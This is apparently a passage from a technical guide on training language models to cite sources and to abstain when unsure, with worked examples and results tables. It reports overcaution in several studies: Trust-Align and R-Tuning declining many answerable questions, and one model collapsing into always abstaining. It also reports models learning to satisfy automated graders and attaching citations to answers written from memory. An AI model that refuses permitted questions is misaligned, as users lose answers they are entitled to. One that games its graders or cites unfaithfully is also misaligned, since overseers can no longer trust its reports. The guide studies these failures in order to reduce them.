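| UNIT, cutting claims | "Isla Marrin was a Scottish botanist. She studied alpine mosses. She left her university post in 1911." |
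| Evidence Rewrite | "Isla Marrin was a Scottish botanist who studied alpine mosses." |
| Recall Rewrite | "Isla Marrin was a Scottish botanist who studied alpine mosses." |
| HALT, removing | "Isla Marrin was a Scottish botanist. She studied alpine mosses." |
| HALT, labelling | The model's draft, with "Unsure" beside the birth details and the dismissal |
| UNIT, marking | The human answer in full, then a note that the birth details are uncertain |
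| SEAL | The human answer in full, but the model can reject "Perth", "1871" and "1911" during training |
| Calibrated hedging | "Isla Marrin was a Scottish botanist who studied alpine mosses. She was probably born around 1870, though I'm not sure where." |

Evidence Rewrite, Recall Rewrite and the removing version of HALT agree here, but they wouldn't always. If the draft had correctly guessed Perth and 1871, Evidence Rewrite and HALT would keep the guess because it is true, which would reward the model for guessing. Recall Rewrite would probably still drop the birth details, since the model is unlikely to repeat a lucky guess across five differently worded questions.

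### Whether marking makes errors less serious

A marked error is still an error, so labelling a false claim "Unsure" doesn't lower the error rate of a scorer that ignores labels. It can lower the harm if the label falls on the false claim and the reader takes notice. For one false claim, the expected harm that remains is

harm if believed × (1 − chance of a mark × chance that the reader heeds it)

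Suppose the wrong birth details in the model's draft about Marrin do 1 unit of harm and the false accusation does 50. If the model marks both claims and readers disregard 80% of marked claims, the expected harm falls from 51 to about 10, though the number of false claims stays the same. If it marks only the birth details, the expected harm is still 50.2. Removing both claims reduces it to zero.

UNIT's marks are too inaccurate to prevent much harm. In the earlier illustration they covered 29% of false claims, so if all errors were equally serious, checking every marked claim would prevent at most 29% of the harm. Marking a random quarter of the claims would prevent 25%. Readers would also spend time checking true claims, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the marks may add to the burden of fact-checking. Their tests were scored automatically, so they don't show whether people read the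 closing list or act on it. One reason to prefer marks placed next to each claim is that a reader who copies a single sentence from the biography won't copy the list with it.

Marking probably suits mild errors that are easy to check, such as a birth year, where a rough date is more useful than none. It works poorly for accusations, because "Unsure" beside a claim of fraud still spreads the claim. Removal can also do harm. When asked about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, the standard model in Becker and colleagues' study made 21 claims, all supported, while the Recall Rewrite model refused to answer. A developer could remove doubtful accusations and doses and mark doubtful dates, but none of these methods accounts for harm. HALT's labels depend on whether a fragment is correct and UNIT's on how uncertain the model is, so neither treats a false accusation of fraud as worse than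 a wrong birth year.

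## Teaching a model to answer and cite from supplied documents

The training data in the last two sections depends on which facts a model has learned. When software retrieves documents and puts them in the prompt, the model can answer questions about facts it never learned, and readers can check its answers against those documents. To do this well, the model has to cite passages that support its claims and abstain when no passage answers the question.

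Small models don't reliably answer or cite from supplied documents when given instructions alone. Song and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B five retrieved documents for each question in ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 94% of the questions. With a prompt that also included instructions about refusing, it answered none, although the documents contained at least part of the answer to 610 of the 948 questions.

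Two early projects trained models to show their evidence. In WebGPT (2021), OpenAI fine-tuned a model to answer questions using a web browser. In GopherCite (2022), DeepMind trained one to support its answers with quotations. Both models learned from people's preferences between whole answers, so one score had to cover the facts, the evidence and the writing. Later work mostly trains models to put a document's number after each sentence it supports, which lets developers check every sentence separately.

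### Making cited answers to imitate

People rarely write answers with a citation after every sentence, so developers usually make the examples automatically:

1. Take a question that comes with a list of facts a good answer should include.
2. Retrieve a few relevant passages, often five.
3. Have a stronger model write an answer that cites them.
4. Use an entailment model to check whether each sentence follows from the passages it cites.
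5. Fine-tune on the answers that pass, or on the best of several attempts.

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* splits these steps into two rounds. Even with examples in its prompt, untuned Llama 2 7B cited sources for very few of its sentences, so the researchers first trained it to imitate cited answers from ChatGPT. Those answers were poor examples to imitate. In one three-sentence answer, ChatGPT left two sentences without supporting citations, gave the third an irrelevant citation, and missed the correct figure, which appeared in two of the passages.

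In the next round, the model learned from its own best answers, a method called *rejection sampling*. It wrote each answer one sentence at a time. At each step, it wrote two continuations of each of eight partial answers, and software scored all sixteen and kept the best eight. The highest-scoring complete answer became a training example.

The entailment model is the weak point of this process. Like Song and colleagues, the researchers used one entailment model both to choose training answers and to grade the finished model. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from the finished model learning to write answers that the entailment model accepts, including ones it accepts by mistake.

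### Scoring each sentence and citation

The score in *Fine-grained Rewards* adds or subtracts 0.2 points for every item it checks:

R = 0.2 × [(expected facts included − missed) + (sentences supported − unsupported) + (citations that help − don't help)]

If an answer includes two of three expected facts, has support for two of its three sentences, and has three helpful citations out of four, it scores 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.8.

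The researchers also used this score for reinforcement learning. They gave the reward for each sentence at the end of that sentence and the reward for each citation at its closing bracket, so the model could learn which part had failed. On almost every measure, this worked better than giving the total reward at the end of the response. Rejection sampling generally helped more than reinforcement learning, and using one after the other worked best. The resulting model beat ChatGPT by an average of 4.0% on ASQA, 0.9% on QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, and 10.6% on ELI5, whose questions ask for explanations. The comparison used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is weak by today's standards.

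The formula does little to encourage abstention. Suppose the passages contain none of three expected facts. Replying "I couldn't find an answer" loses 0.6 for the missing facts and 0.2 for an unsupported sentence, for a total of −0.8. Copying an irrelevant sentence from a passage and citing it correctly also loses 0.6, but gains 0.4 for the sentence and its citation, for a total of −0.2. Training on citation quality alone can therefore push a model towards well-cited but unhelpful answers.

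*Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses irrelevant citations. Its method, Automatic Preference Optimization (APO), starts with supervised fine-tuning on 6,330 cited answers from existing datasets. The model then writes 95,263 pairs of statements, each with a good statement and a deliberately bad one. It writes the good statement from relevant passages, and the bad one either from irrelevant passages or by following an instruction to make a particular mistake.

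To illustrate the mistakes, suppose a user asks why Isla Marrin, the invented botanist from the previous section, left her university post. One passage says she resigned in 1911 because of failing eyesight and a pay cut. Another says her colleague Tom Reid resigned in 1913 to run a plant nursery.

| Mistake | Bad statement |
|---|---|
| Supported but irrelevant | "Tom Reid resigned in 1913 to run a plant nursery." |
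| Fabricated | "Marrin resigned after a dispute over faked specimens." |
| Wrongly combined | "Marrin resigned in 1911 to run a plant nursery." |
| Incomplete | "Marrin resigned because of a pay cut." |

Li and colleagues left out statements that were both irrelevant and unsupported because a model could reject them too easily. The method treats an incomplete explanation and a false accusation as the same kind of failure and weights them equally.

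APO changes how DPO handles these pairs. Let *g* be the logarithm of how many times more probable a text has become since preference training began. For one pair, ordinary DPO minimises

−log σ(β × (g_good − g_bad))

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training responds to the difference. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. Ordinary DPO applies this to whole answers, while APO averages the difference over statements, so one bad sentence doesn't condemn the good ones around it. Li and colleagues also return to the earlier supervised examples at intervals to limit overfitting. They report better citation scores than the methods they compared on ASQA, ELI5 and StrategyQA, along with better answers.

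### Giving a citation number a meaning

A citation number refers to a different document in every prompt. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that models treat these numbers as generic placeholders, which leads to wrong or non-existent citations. The method replaces each number's internal representation with the average representation of all the words in the document it refers to.

During training, a small classifier predicts whether the next item should be a word or a citation. For a citation, the model compares its current internal state with each document's average and picks the closest match. Training also increases the attention from later words to earlier citations, especially recent ones.

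Yu and colleagues compared C2-Cite with FRONT, a 2024 method that trains a model on cited answers written by GPT, then uses DPO to train it to prefer those answers to a weaker model's. All the models in the table are versions of Llama 3 8B. The scores are averages over ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, and the last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Citation F1 | Answer correctness |
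|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| FRONT | 50.3 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic cited answers | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| C2-Cite on the same data | 53.2 | 24.3 |
| C2-Cite without document content in the citation numbers | 37.8 | 19.7 |
| C2-Cite without the extra attention training | 46.6 | 23.2 |

C2-Cite beats FRONT by 2.9 points on citations and 3.6 on correctness, though FRONT used different training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data is a fairer comparison, and C2-Cite scores 20 points higher than it on citations. Most of that gain disappears if the citation numbers carry no document content.

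Better citations can come with worse answers. FRONT scored lower on correctness than simple prompting, with about half the score on QAMPARI (9.5 against 18.6). Yu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the synthetic answers with citations gave lower correctness than fine-tuning on the same answers with the citations removed. They suggest that citation markers distract the model from the content, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

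### Trust-Align: citing and abstaining in one dataset

None of these scores measure whether a model abstains when its documents are insufficient. In tests by Song and colleagues, a FRONT-trained model answered nearly every question, whatever the documents contained. The training data for their own method, Trust-Align, includes questions whose documents are insufficient.

The researchers took about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, mainly from groups that a language model had rated harder to answer without extra information. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents and found five that together covered as many of the reference claims as all 100. An entailment model then identified which claims each document supported. The researchers recombined the documents to make 69,503 question-document sets in which the documents supported all, some or none of the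 claims.

For the unanswerable sets, the researchers chose documents that resembled the useful ones but supported no reference claim. For a question about Marrin's birthplace, these might describe her mosses and her resignation. Documents about football would be a much easier test, because the model could learn to abstain whenever the documents were off topic. The researchers also shuffled the documents so that the model could not use their position as a clue.

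The labels have two limitations. A question can get the wrong label if a document contains a correct answer that isn't among the reference claims. Also, if the documents support only one claim out of five, the preferred answer gives that claim but isn't required to warn that the rest is missing, so the model isn't deliberately trained to abstain on part of a question.

GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers by turning the supported claims into prose and tagging each one. A program then replaced the tags with citations to the smallest set of documents it could find that covered the claims, so GPT-4 never chose the citations. When the supplied documents could not answer the question, the preferred answer was a standard refusal.

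The researchers also needed realistic bad answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the original datasets and ran it on all 69,503 sets. Of its answers, 28,518 had no errors and the other 40,985 had at least one of five faults. The last three faults in the table can occur together.

| Fault | Answers | Weight | Size of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers although the documents are insufficient | 13,067 | 0.50 | 1 |
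| Abstains although the documents are sufficient | 8,786 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Includes redundant citations | 12,656 | 0.34 | 1 − citation precision |
| Includes citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 | 0.26 | 1 − citation recall |
| Misses expected claims | 14,783 | 0.40 | 1 − answer F1 |

An answer's *severity score* is the sum of each fault's size times its weight. With citation precision of 0.5, citation recall of 0.4 and an answer F1 of 0.6, it is

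0.34 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.17 + 0.156 + 0.16 = 0.486

The researchers ranked faulty answers by this score, separately for answerable and unanswerable sets, and kept the top half of each. This left about 19,000 faulty answers, which they paired with the preferred answers for DPO.

The score selects training pairs and doesn't measure harm to users. The last three weights are each fault's share of the combined count for those three faults. Redundant citations weigh more than unsupported ones because LLaMA-2-7B produced them more often, although an unsupported citation is more likely to mislead a reader. Answering without evidence adds 0.50 whether the question is about a film or a drug dose. If these answers have no other scored fault, as the counts suggest, they all tie at 0.50.

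### What Trust-Align gained and lost

The table compares FRONT and Trust-Align on LLaMA-3-8B. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the published response rates and grounded-refusal scores. The other columns give the three parts of Trust-Score, each out of 100.

| Test and method | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined | Grounded refusals | Grounded citations | Answer correctness |
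|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, FRONT | 609 of 610 | 8 of 338 | 41.6 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ASQA, Trust-Align | 416 of 610 | 219 of 338 | 65.5 | 88.3 | 53.9 |
| QAMPARI, FRONT | 295 of 295 | 0 of 705 | 22.8 | 20.4 | 13.5 |
| QAMPARI, Trust-Align | 147 of 295 | 628 of 705 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 35.4 |
| ELI5, FRONT | 207 of 207 | 5 of 793 | 17.9 | 44.7 | 19.0 |
| ELI5, Trust-Align | 73 of 207 | 711 of 793 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 20.8 |

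Trust-Align declined most of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 32% of the answerable ones on ASQA, 50% on QAMPARI and 65% on ELI5. The grounded-refusal score hides much of this over-abstention.

We can use the break-even formula from the section on supervised data to estimate whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. If we assume that every answer to an answerable question is right and every answer to an unanswerable one is wrong, Trust-Align does better when τ is above 0.48 on ASQA, 0.19 on QAMPARI and 0.16 on ELI5. This assumption overstates both models' accuracy, since some of their answers to answerable questions are wrong.

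These thresholds are low because retrieval was poor. The documents were insufficient for 36%, 71% and 79% of the questions. If a better search engine made 90% of ASQA questions answerable, and both models still answered the same share of answerable and unanswerable questions, Trust-Align would give about 28 fewer supported answers and about 6 fewer unsupported ones per hundred questions than the other model. Its break-even threshold would rise to 0.82. A developer should therefore train and test with the retrieval system that the model will use.

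The citation figures need a similar check, because the score covers only answered questions and a model can raise it by skipping hard ones. Song and colleagues also trained a version without unanswerable examples, and it answered every ASQA question. Its citation score was 81.4, compared with 66.1 for FRONT, so about 15 points of Trust-Align's 22-point gain came without any abstention.

Trust-Align had a mixed effect on answer correctness. It scored higher than the competing methods for all nine models on QAMPARI, five on ELI5 and two on ASQA. The measure gives no credit when a model declines an answerable question, which lowers its score most noticeably on ASQA, where most questions are answerable. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, for example, the Trust-Align model was slightly more correct than FRONT on the questions it answered (54.6% against 52.9%), but it answered 89% of the answerable questions,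 compared with 99% for FRONT.

LLaMA-3-8B learned most of its refusal behaviour without preference pairs. After only supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, it scored 66.1 for grounded refusals on ASQA, 71.1 on QAMPARI and 65.1 on ELI5, all slightly higher than after DPO. DPO mainly improved citations, by 7.3, 10.8 and 3.4 points respectively. A developer with a small budget could start with the supervised data and add preference pairs if the citations aren't good enough.

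The division into five faults matters less than you would expect from the design. In an experiment with LLaMA-2-7B on ASQA, leaving out the examples for any one group of faults (answers, citations or refusals) lowered Trust-Score by 1.3 to 1.5 points, while leaving out all three groups lowered it by 1.5.

On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that wasn't in the training data, LLaMA-3-8B had a Trust-Score of 54.9 with Trust-Align, compared with 37.3 with FRONT. But the Trust-Align model answered only 16% of the questions, and the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B answered 7%.

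### When the model knows the answer but the documents don't contain it

Under Trust-Score, a model that knows the capital of France should still refuse to name it if the documents don't mention it. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) count the same refusal as a mistake. They first tested what models knew without documents, using a version of Gekhman and colleagues' categories, then added relevant and irrelevant passages.

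Irrelevant passages made the models abstain on questions they could otherwise answer. Qwen-2.5-7B refused none of the questions it knew when it had no documents, but refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages. When one of the ten passages was useful, it refused no questions and answered 86.3% of all questions correctly.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model with several methods. All except R-Tuning, which uses no documents, put passages in the training prompts. "Good outcomes" are correct answers plus refusals to answer questions when the model didn't know the answer.

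| Training | Good outcomes, ten irrelevant passages | Known questions refused, ten irrelevant passages | Good outcomes, one useful passage in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 35.5% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 45.7% | 67.8% | 83.0% |
| Irrelevant passages, answering only if known | 62.0% | 27.0% | 78.7% |
| Relevant and irrelevant passages, always answering | 43.0% | 0% | 82.0% |
| The last two sets together | 46.0% | 2.0% | 82.7% |

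R-Tuning nearly doubled how often the model refused questions it knew the answers to. Training with irrelevant passages gave the best results when retrieval failed, but the model refused 23% of all questions when a useful passage was present, apparently because it had learned to rely on its memory more than on the documents. Untuned Qwen did best when one passage was useful. Combining two kinds of training data didn't give the model the advantages of both, so no version was best with both good and bad retrieval.

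Zhou and colleagues got better results by adding a decision step outside the model. Their software samples repeated answers with and without the passages and uses their consistency to decide whether to answer with the passages, answer without them or abstain. With ten irrelevant passages, this raised the rate of good outcomes for the model in the third row of the table to 72.9% and cut refusals of known questions to 17.6%. But the method needs many samples per question, and the researchers demonstrated it with only irrelevant passages.

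Which study's rule is better depends on the system's purpose. In hospital software meant to follow the hospital's own drug protocols, an answer from memory could be dangerous even if it's usually right, but refusing to name the capital of France because a search failed wastes the user's time. A model could also say that the documents don't contain the answer and then offer what it remembers without a citation, though neither study trains a model to do this.

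### Which sentences people want cited

ALCE's citation recall treats every sentence as equally in need of a source. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked people to compare sentences. They took 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged for problems such as vague wording, doubtful claims or missing medical sources, and grouped them into eight categories. In each of 3,000 pairs, a participant chose the sentence that needed a citation more. After removing broken sentences, they had 2,596 judgments.

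Participants chose medical sentences over every other category, from 57% of the time against jargon to 76% against vague statements. This is some evidence that readers want sources most where an error could do the most harm, although participants weren't asked to judge harm.

Even the best of 11 language models, DeepSeek, made the same choice as people only 62.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Models tended to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did. Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. Models tended to choose sentences with numbers less often than people did. Mistral Small chose them 48.0% of the time, compared with 61.9% for people. Llama 70B also chose sentences with people's names less often, at 41.3% compared with 51.7% for people. Small errors in numbers and names can do serious harm,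 as with a dose or an accusation.

DPO on half the human judgments raised agreement by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.1% for Llama 3B and 9.7% for Mistral Large, but lowered it by 1.6% for Llama 70B and 0.2% for Mistral Small. These are relative changes, so Llama 1B rose only from about 50% to about 56%, still below the untuned Llama 70B.

Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how often two people would agree and how much the models could improve. Editors had also found fault with the sentences, so they may not resemble a chatbot's usual output. Still, a developer could use the results to give medical claims, numbers and names more weight in a citation reward, so that a missing source for a dose would lower the reward more than a missing source for a film's release year.

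### Citations attached to remembered answers

Every citation measure used in these experiments would accept an unfaithful citation, in which the model writes a claim from memory and cites a passage that supports it.

Song and colleagues looked for signs that models were answering from memory by counting correct claims that appeared in a model's answer but not in its documents. On ASQA, these made up 12.7% of claims for GPT-4 and 8.7% for LLaMA-3-8B after Trust-Align. On QAMPARI, about 4% of the Trust-Align model's wrong answers were absent from the documents, compared with 16% for the untuned model. Training therefore seems to reduce reliance on memory, but some remains. The researchers acknowledge that the counts miss the most relevant case, in which a model answers from memory and the answer also appears in a document.

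One method compared with Trust-Align is unfaithful by design. The model answers without seeing any documents, and software then attaches the most similar passages as citations. With LLaMA-3-8B on ASQA, this method scored 28.0 for citations, compared with 88.3 for Trust-Align. A small model apparently can't get a high score by answering from memory and having citations added afterward, which suggests that the trained model does use the documents. This argument is weaker for large models, because they have memorized more of what the documents contain.

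C2-Cite links citation numbers more closely to document content, which might make citations more faithful, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this. Their attention maps show that a sentence after a citation is more closely tied to the sentence before it. This is evidence that the answer is better connected, but it doesn't show whether either sentence came from the cited document.

A more direct test would change the document. Suppose a model learned in training that Marrin resigned in 1911, and a tester changes the year in the passage to 1921. The model will answer 1921 if it relies on the passage. If it relies on memory, it will answer 1911 and may still cite the passage. A tester could also remove the cited passage and measure how much the claim's probability falls. This removal test is harder to interpret when the model already knows the fact, because the claim may stay probable even if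 the model used the passage. Developers could turn either test into a training reward.

A citation that supports a claim is useful to a reader checking that claim, even if it is unfaithful because the model answered from memory. Faithfulness matters most when the documents and the model's memory disagree. If a hospital lowers the maximum dose of a drug, a model working from memory may give the old dose and cite the new protocol. An entailment check should catch this error, but only if someone runs it and the checker compares the doses correctly. Tests whose documents mostly agree with the model's memory can't show how often such errors will happen.

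## Rewarding abstention with preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, but developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which can undo that training if the reward is wrong. For mathematics and coding, the usual reward is one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, which favours guessing over abstaining.

### What a right-or-wrong reward does to abstention

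Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three test sets, refusal rates after training ranged from 0% to 16%. Shi and colleagues call this drop in refusals the *hallucination tax*.

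To address this, they added unanswerable problems to the training set. They made these by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit solvable ones, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The edited version omits the starting number, so many answers fit. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with the edited problems worked out that information was missing and answered "I don't know".

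On an edited problem, the model earned the point only by answering "I don't know." The table shows the results of replacing 10% of the training set with edited problems.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary RL | Qwen2.5-7B, 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RL | Llama-3.1-8B, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, unanswerable word problems | 1% | 81% | 0% | 79% |
| Declined, unanswerable factual questions | 1% | 94% | 1% | 70% |
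| Right, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 88% | 83% | 79% |
| Right, AMC 2023 (competition problems) | 55% | 47% | 15% | 12% |

Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable had little effect, and the smallest model needed 30% before it declined reliably. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. The researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits by hand and judged about 87% to be sound, so training probably rewarded the model for giving up on some problems it could have solved.

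Another limitation is that this reward teaches a model to spot unanswerable questions but gives it no incentive to abstain when an answerable question is too hard for it. Suppose a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, and the question has probability *q* of being unanswerable. Answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns *q*, so the model should answer whenever p > q. If a question is clearly answerable, *q* is close to zero, and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining.

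The result on factual questions is limited evidence of a broader effect because the test consists of questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. None of the study's answerable tests covered factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on this test.

### Preference pairs

Preference optimisation can teach abstention by comparing answers directly. Developers first sort questions into known and unknown, as they do for supervised data, and then build pairs like these:

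| Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Known | The right answer | A wrong answer the model sometimes gives |
| Unknown | "I don't know" | The model's wrong answer |

The pairs in the top row guard against over-abstention. Without them, "I don't know" would appear only as a preferred answer, and training could make it more likely on every question. Adding pairs in which the reference answer is preferred to a wrong answer on unknown questions would train the model to state facts it hasn't learned. Trust-Align used similar pairs for questions that came with documents.

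A preference pair shows which of two answers is better but not by how much. Preferring "I don't know" to a wrong drug dose therefore counts the same as preferring it to a wrong film date. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) introduce a way to quantify this difference, but they apply it to true and false answers, not abstentions.

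Their method, F-DPO, starts from the problem that people often prefer a fluent falsehood. Asked for the capital of Australia, they may choose a confident sentence about Sydney over the single word "Canberra". F-DPO gives each answer a label *h*, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer has a hallucination and the rejected one doesn't, F-DPO swaps them. This step is called *label flipping*. It then minimises

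−log σ(β × (g_good − g_bad − λ × Δh))

As in the previous section, *g* is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since preference training began. Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer has a hallucination, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the same as in ordinary DPO when Δh is 0, but when Δh is 1, the *margin* λ keeps the loss high until *g* is much larger for the factual answer than for the rejected one.

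Suppose β = 0.1 and the gap g_good − g_bad has already reached 30. Ordinary DPO now pushes the two answers apart with only about 5% of its maximum force. With λ = 100, the value that Chaduvula and colleagues recommend, the force is still 99.9% of the maximum. A developer could make training account for the severity of errors by using a larger λ for drug doses than for film trivia, but the experiments used one value for all pairs.

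The data came from a public collection of preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini supplied the factuality labels, and a language model wrote extra bad answers by inserting two or three subtle errors into correct ones. The best-known result is for Qwen3-8B, whose hallucination rate fell from 0.424 to 0.084. Most of the gain over ordinary DPO came from the margin, which on its own lowered the rate from 0.302 to 0.150, compared with 0.280 for flipping alone.

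That rate is an imperfect measure of hallucination. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. The same model had labelled the training data, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they also reflected things other than factual accuracy. In one published example, GPT-4o-mini gave 9 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that declined a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. It gave 1 to an answer that complied, on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal and unethical acts.

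The gain also disappeared on a different set of prompts, AlpacaEval:

| Hallucination rate, Qwen3-8B | Prompts from the training collection | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 42.4% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 30.2% | 2.0% |
| F-DPO | 8.4% | 3.0% |

On prompts from the training collection, GPT-4o-mini also rated nearly half of the untuned model's answers as unhelpful, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. The model evidently struggled with those prompts, and the cause may not have been a lack of factual knowledge. TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, provides better evidence because it needs no judge. Qwen2.5-14B chose the right answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. F-DPO probably makes models somewhat more factual, but by less than the fivefold drop suggests. Gemma-2-2B's hallucination rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6% in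 the paper's own results, contrary to its claim of consistent gains across seven models.

F-DPO may even discourage abstention. The instructions for labelling its training data count an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or missing critical facts, so a plain "I don't know" would probably be labelled as hallucinated.

### A reward with three values

Reinforcement learning can put "I don't know" between a right answer and a wrong one. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. As with the Omniscience Index, this sets the confidence threshold at 0.5. If an abstention earns *a* points instead of 0, the threshold becomes

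τ = (1 + a)/2

so choosing *a* is the same as choosing the price of an error.

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, the benchmark that the ConfQA researchers also used, and tested them with and without retrieved documents. These are the CRAG results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
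| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| SFT on every reference answer | 28.9% | 71.1% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 48.4% | 33.1% |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| RL, three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 56.6% | 19.4% |

With documents, the model trained on the three-valued reward gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the untuned model, so it is better at any value of the threshold τ. Compared with the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward, it gave 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile if τ is above about 0.16. Without documents, the break-even threshold is about 0.09. These trade-offs are far better than those the supervised methods achieved.

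The model is still not safe enough for high-stakes use. About 74% of its answers were right with documents and 70% without, so if τ is above those levels, it does worse than a model that always abstains. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, it answered 15.0% of questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly even with documents.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that 0 was best. But they ranked the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which assumes τ = 0.5. The last two columns below give utility per hundred questions, calculated from their figures.

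| Reward for abstaining | Threshold this implies | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Utility at τ = 0.5 | Utility at τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 15.4 | −5.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 18.6 | −0.4 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.4 | 0.8 |

If errors are expensive, the model that earned half a point for abstaining is the best of the three, as the formula predicts.

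*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same scheme on two smaller models. The models were trained on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold this implies | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
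| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

The reward encourages something close to Granite's collapse into abstention, even though the collapse looks like a training failure. The untuned model got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, so at a threshold of 0.5, answering every question would score lower on average than abstaining. Unless the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right, always abstaining is its best policy.

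Qwen's results make a weaker case for training. When Jha and colleagues gave the untuned model the fifth option, it already scored 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Compared with that baseline, training with a reward of 0 reduced right answers by nearly ten per hundred and removed almost no errors. A reward of +0.3 removed 17 errors but also 17 right answers, which breaks even at a threshold of about 0.5. The test set had only about 100 questions, though, so any of these percentages could be off by ten points.

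### From one group of answers to a training signal

Both studies used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

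Suppose a model answers a question about Isla Marrin's birthplace eight times. Two answers are right, four are wrong, and two are "I don't know". With the three-valued reward, the mean is

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 4 × (−1))/8 = −0.25

The squared differences from the mean are 1.5625 for each right answer, 0.0625 for each abstention and 0.5625 for each wrong answer. They average 0.6875, so the standard deviation is 0.83. A right answer has an advantage of 1.25/0.83 = 1.51, an abstention 0.25/0.83 = 0.30, and a wrong answer −0.75/0.83 = −0.90. The table compares this case with two others.

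| Group of eight | Reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 2 abstained, 4 wrong | Three-valued | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 2 abstained, 4 wrong | Right-or-wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 5 right, 2 abstained, 1 wrong | Three-valued | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, training discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers. Under the three-valued reward, training makes abstention more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong and less likely on questions it usually gets right. Nobody has to label questions as known or unknown beforehand, and the training signal changes as the model improves.

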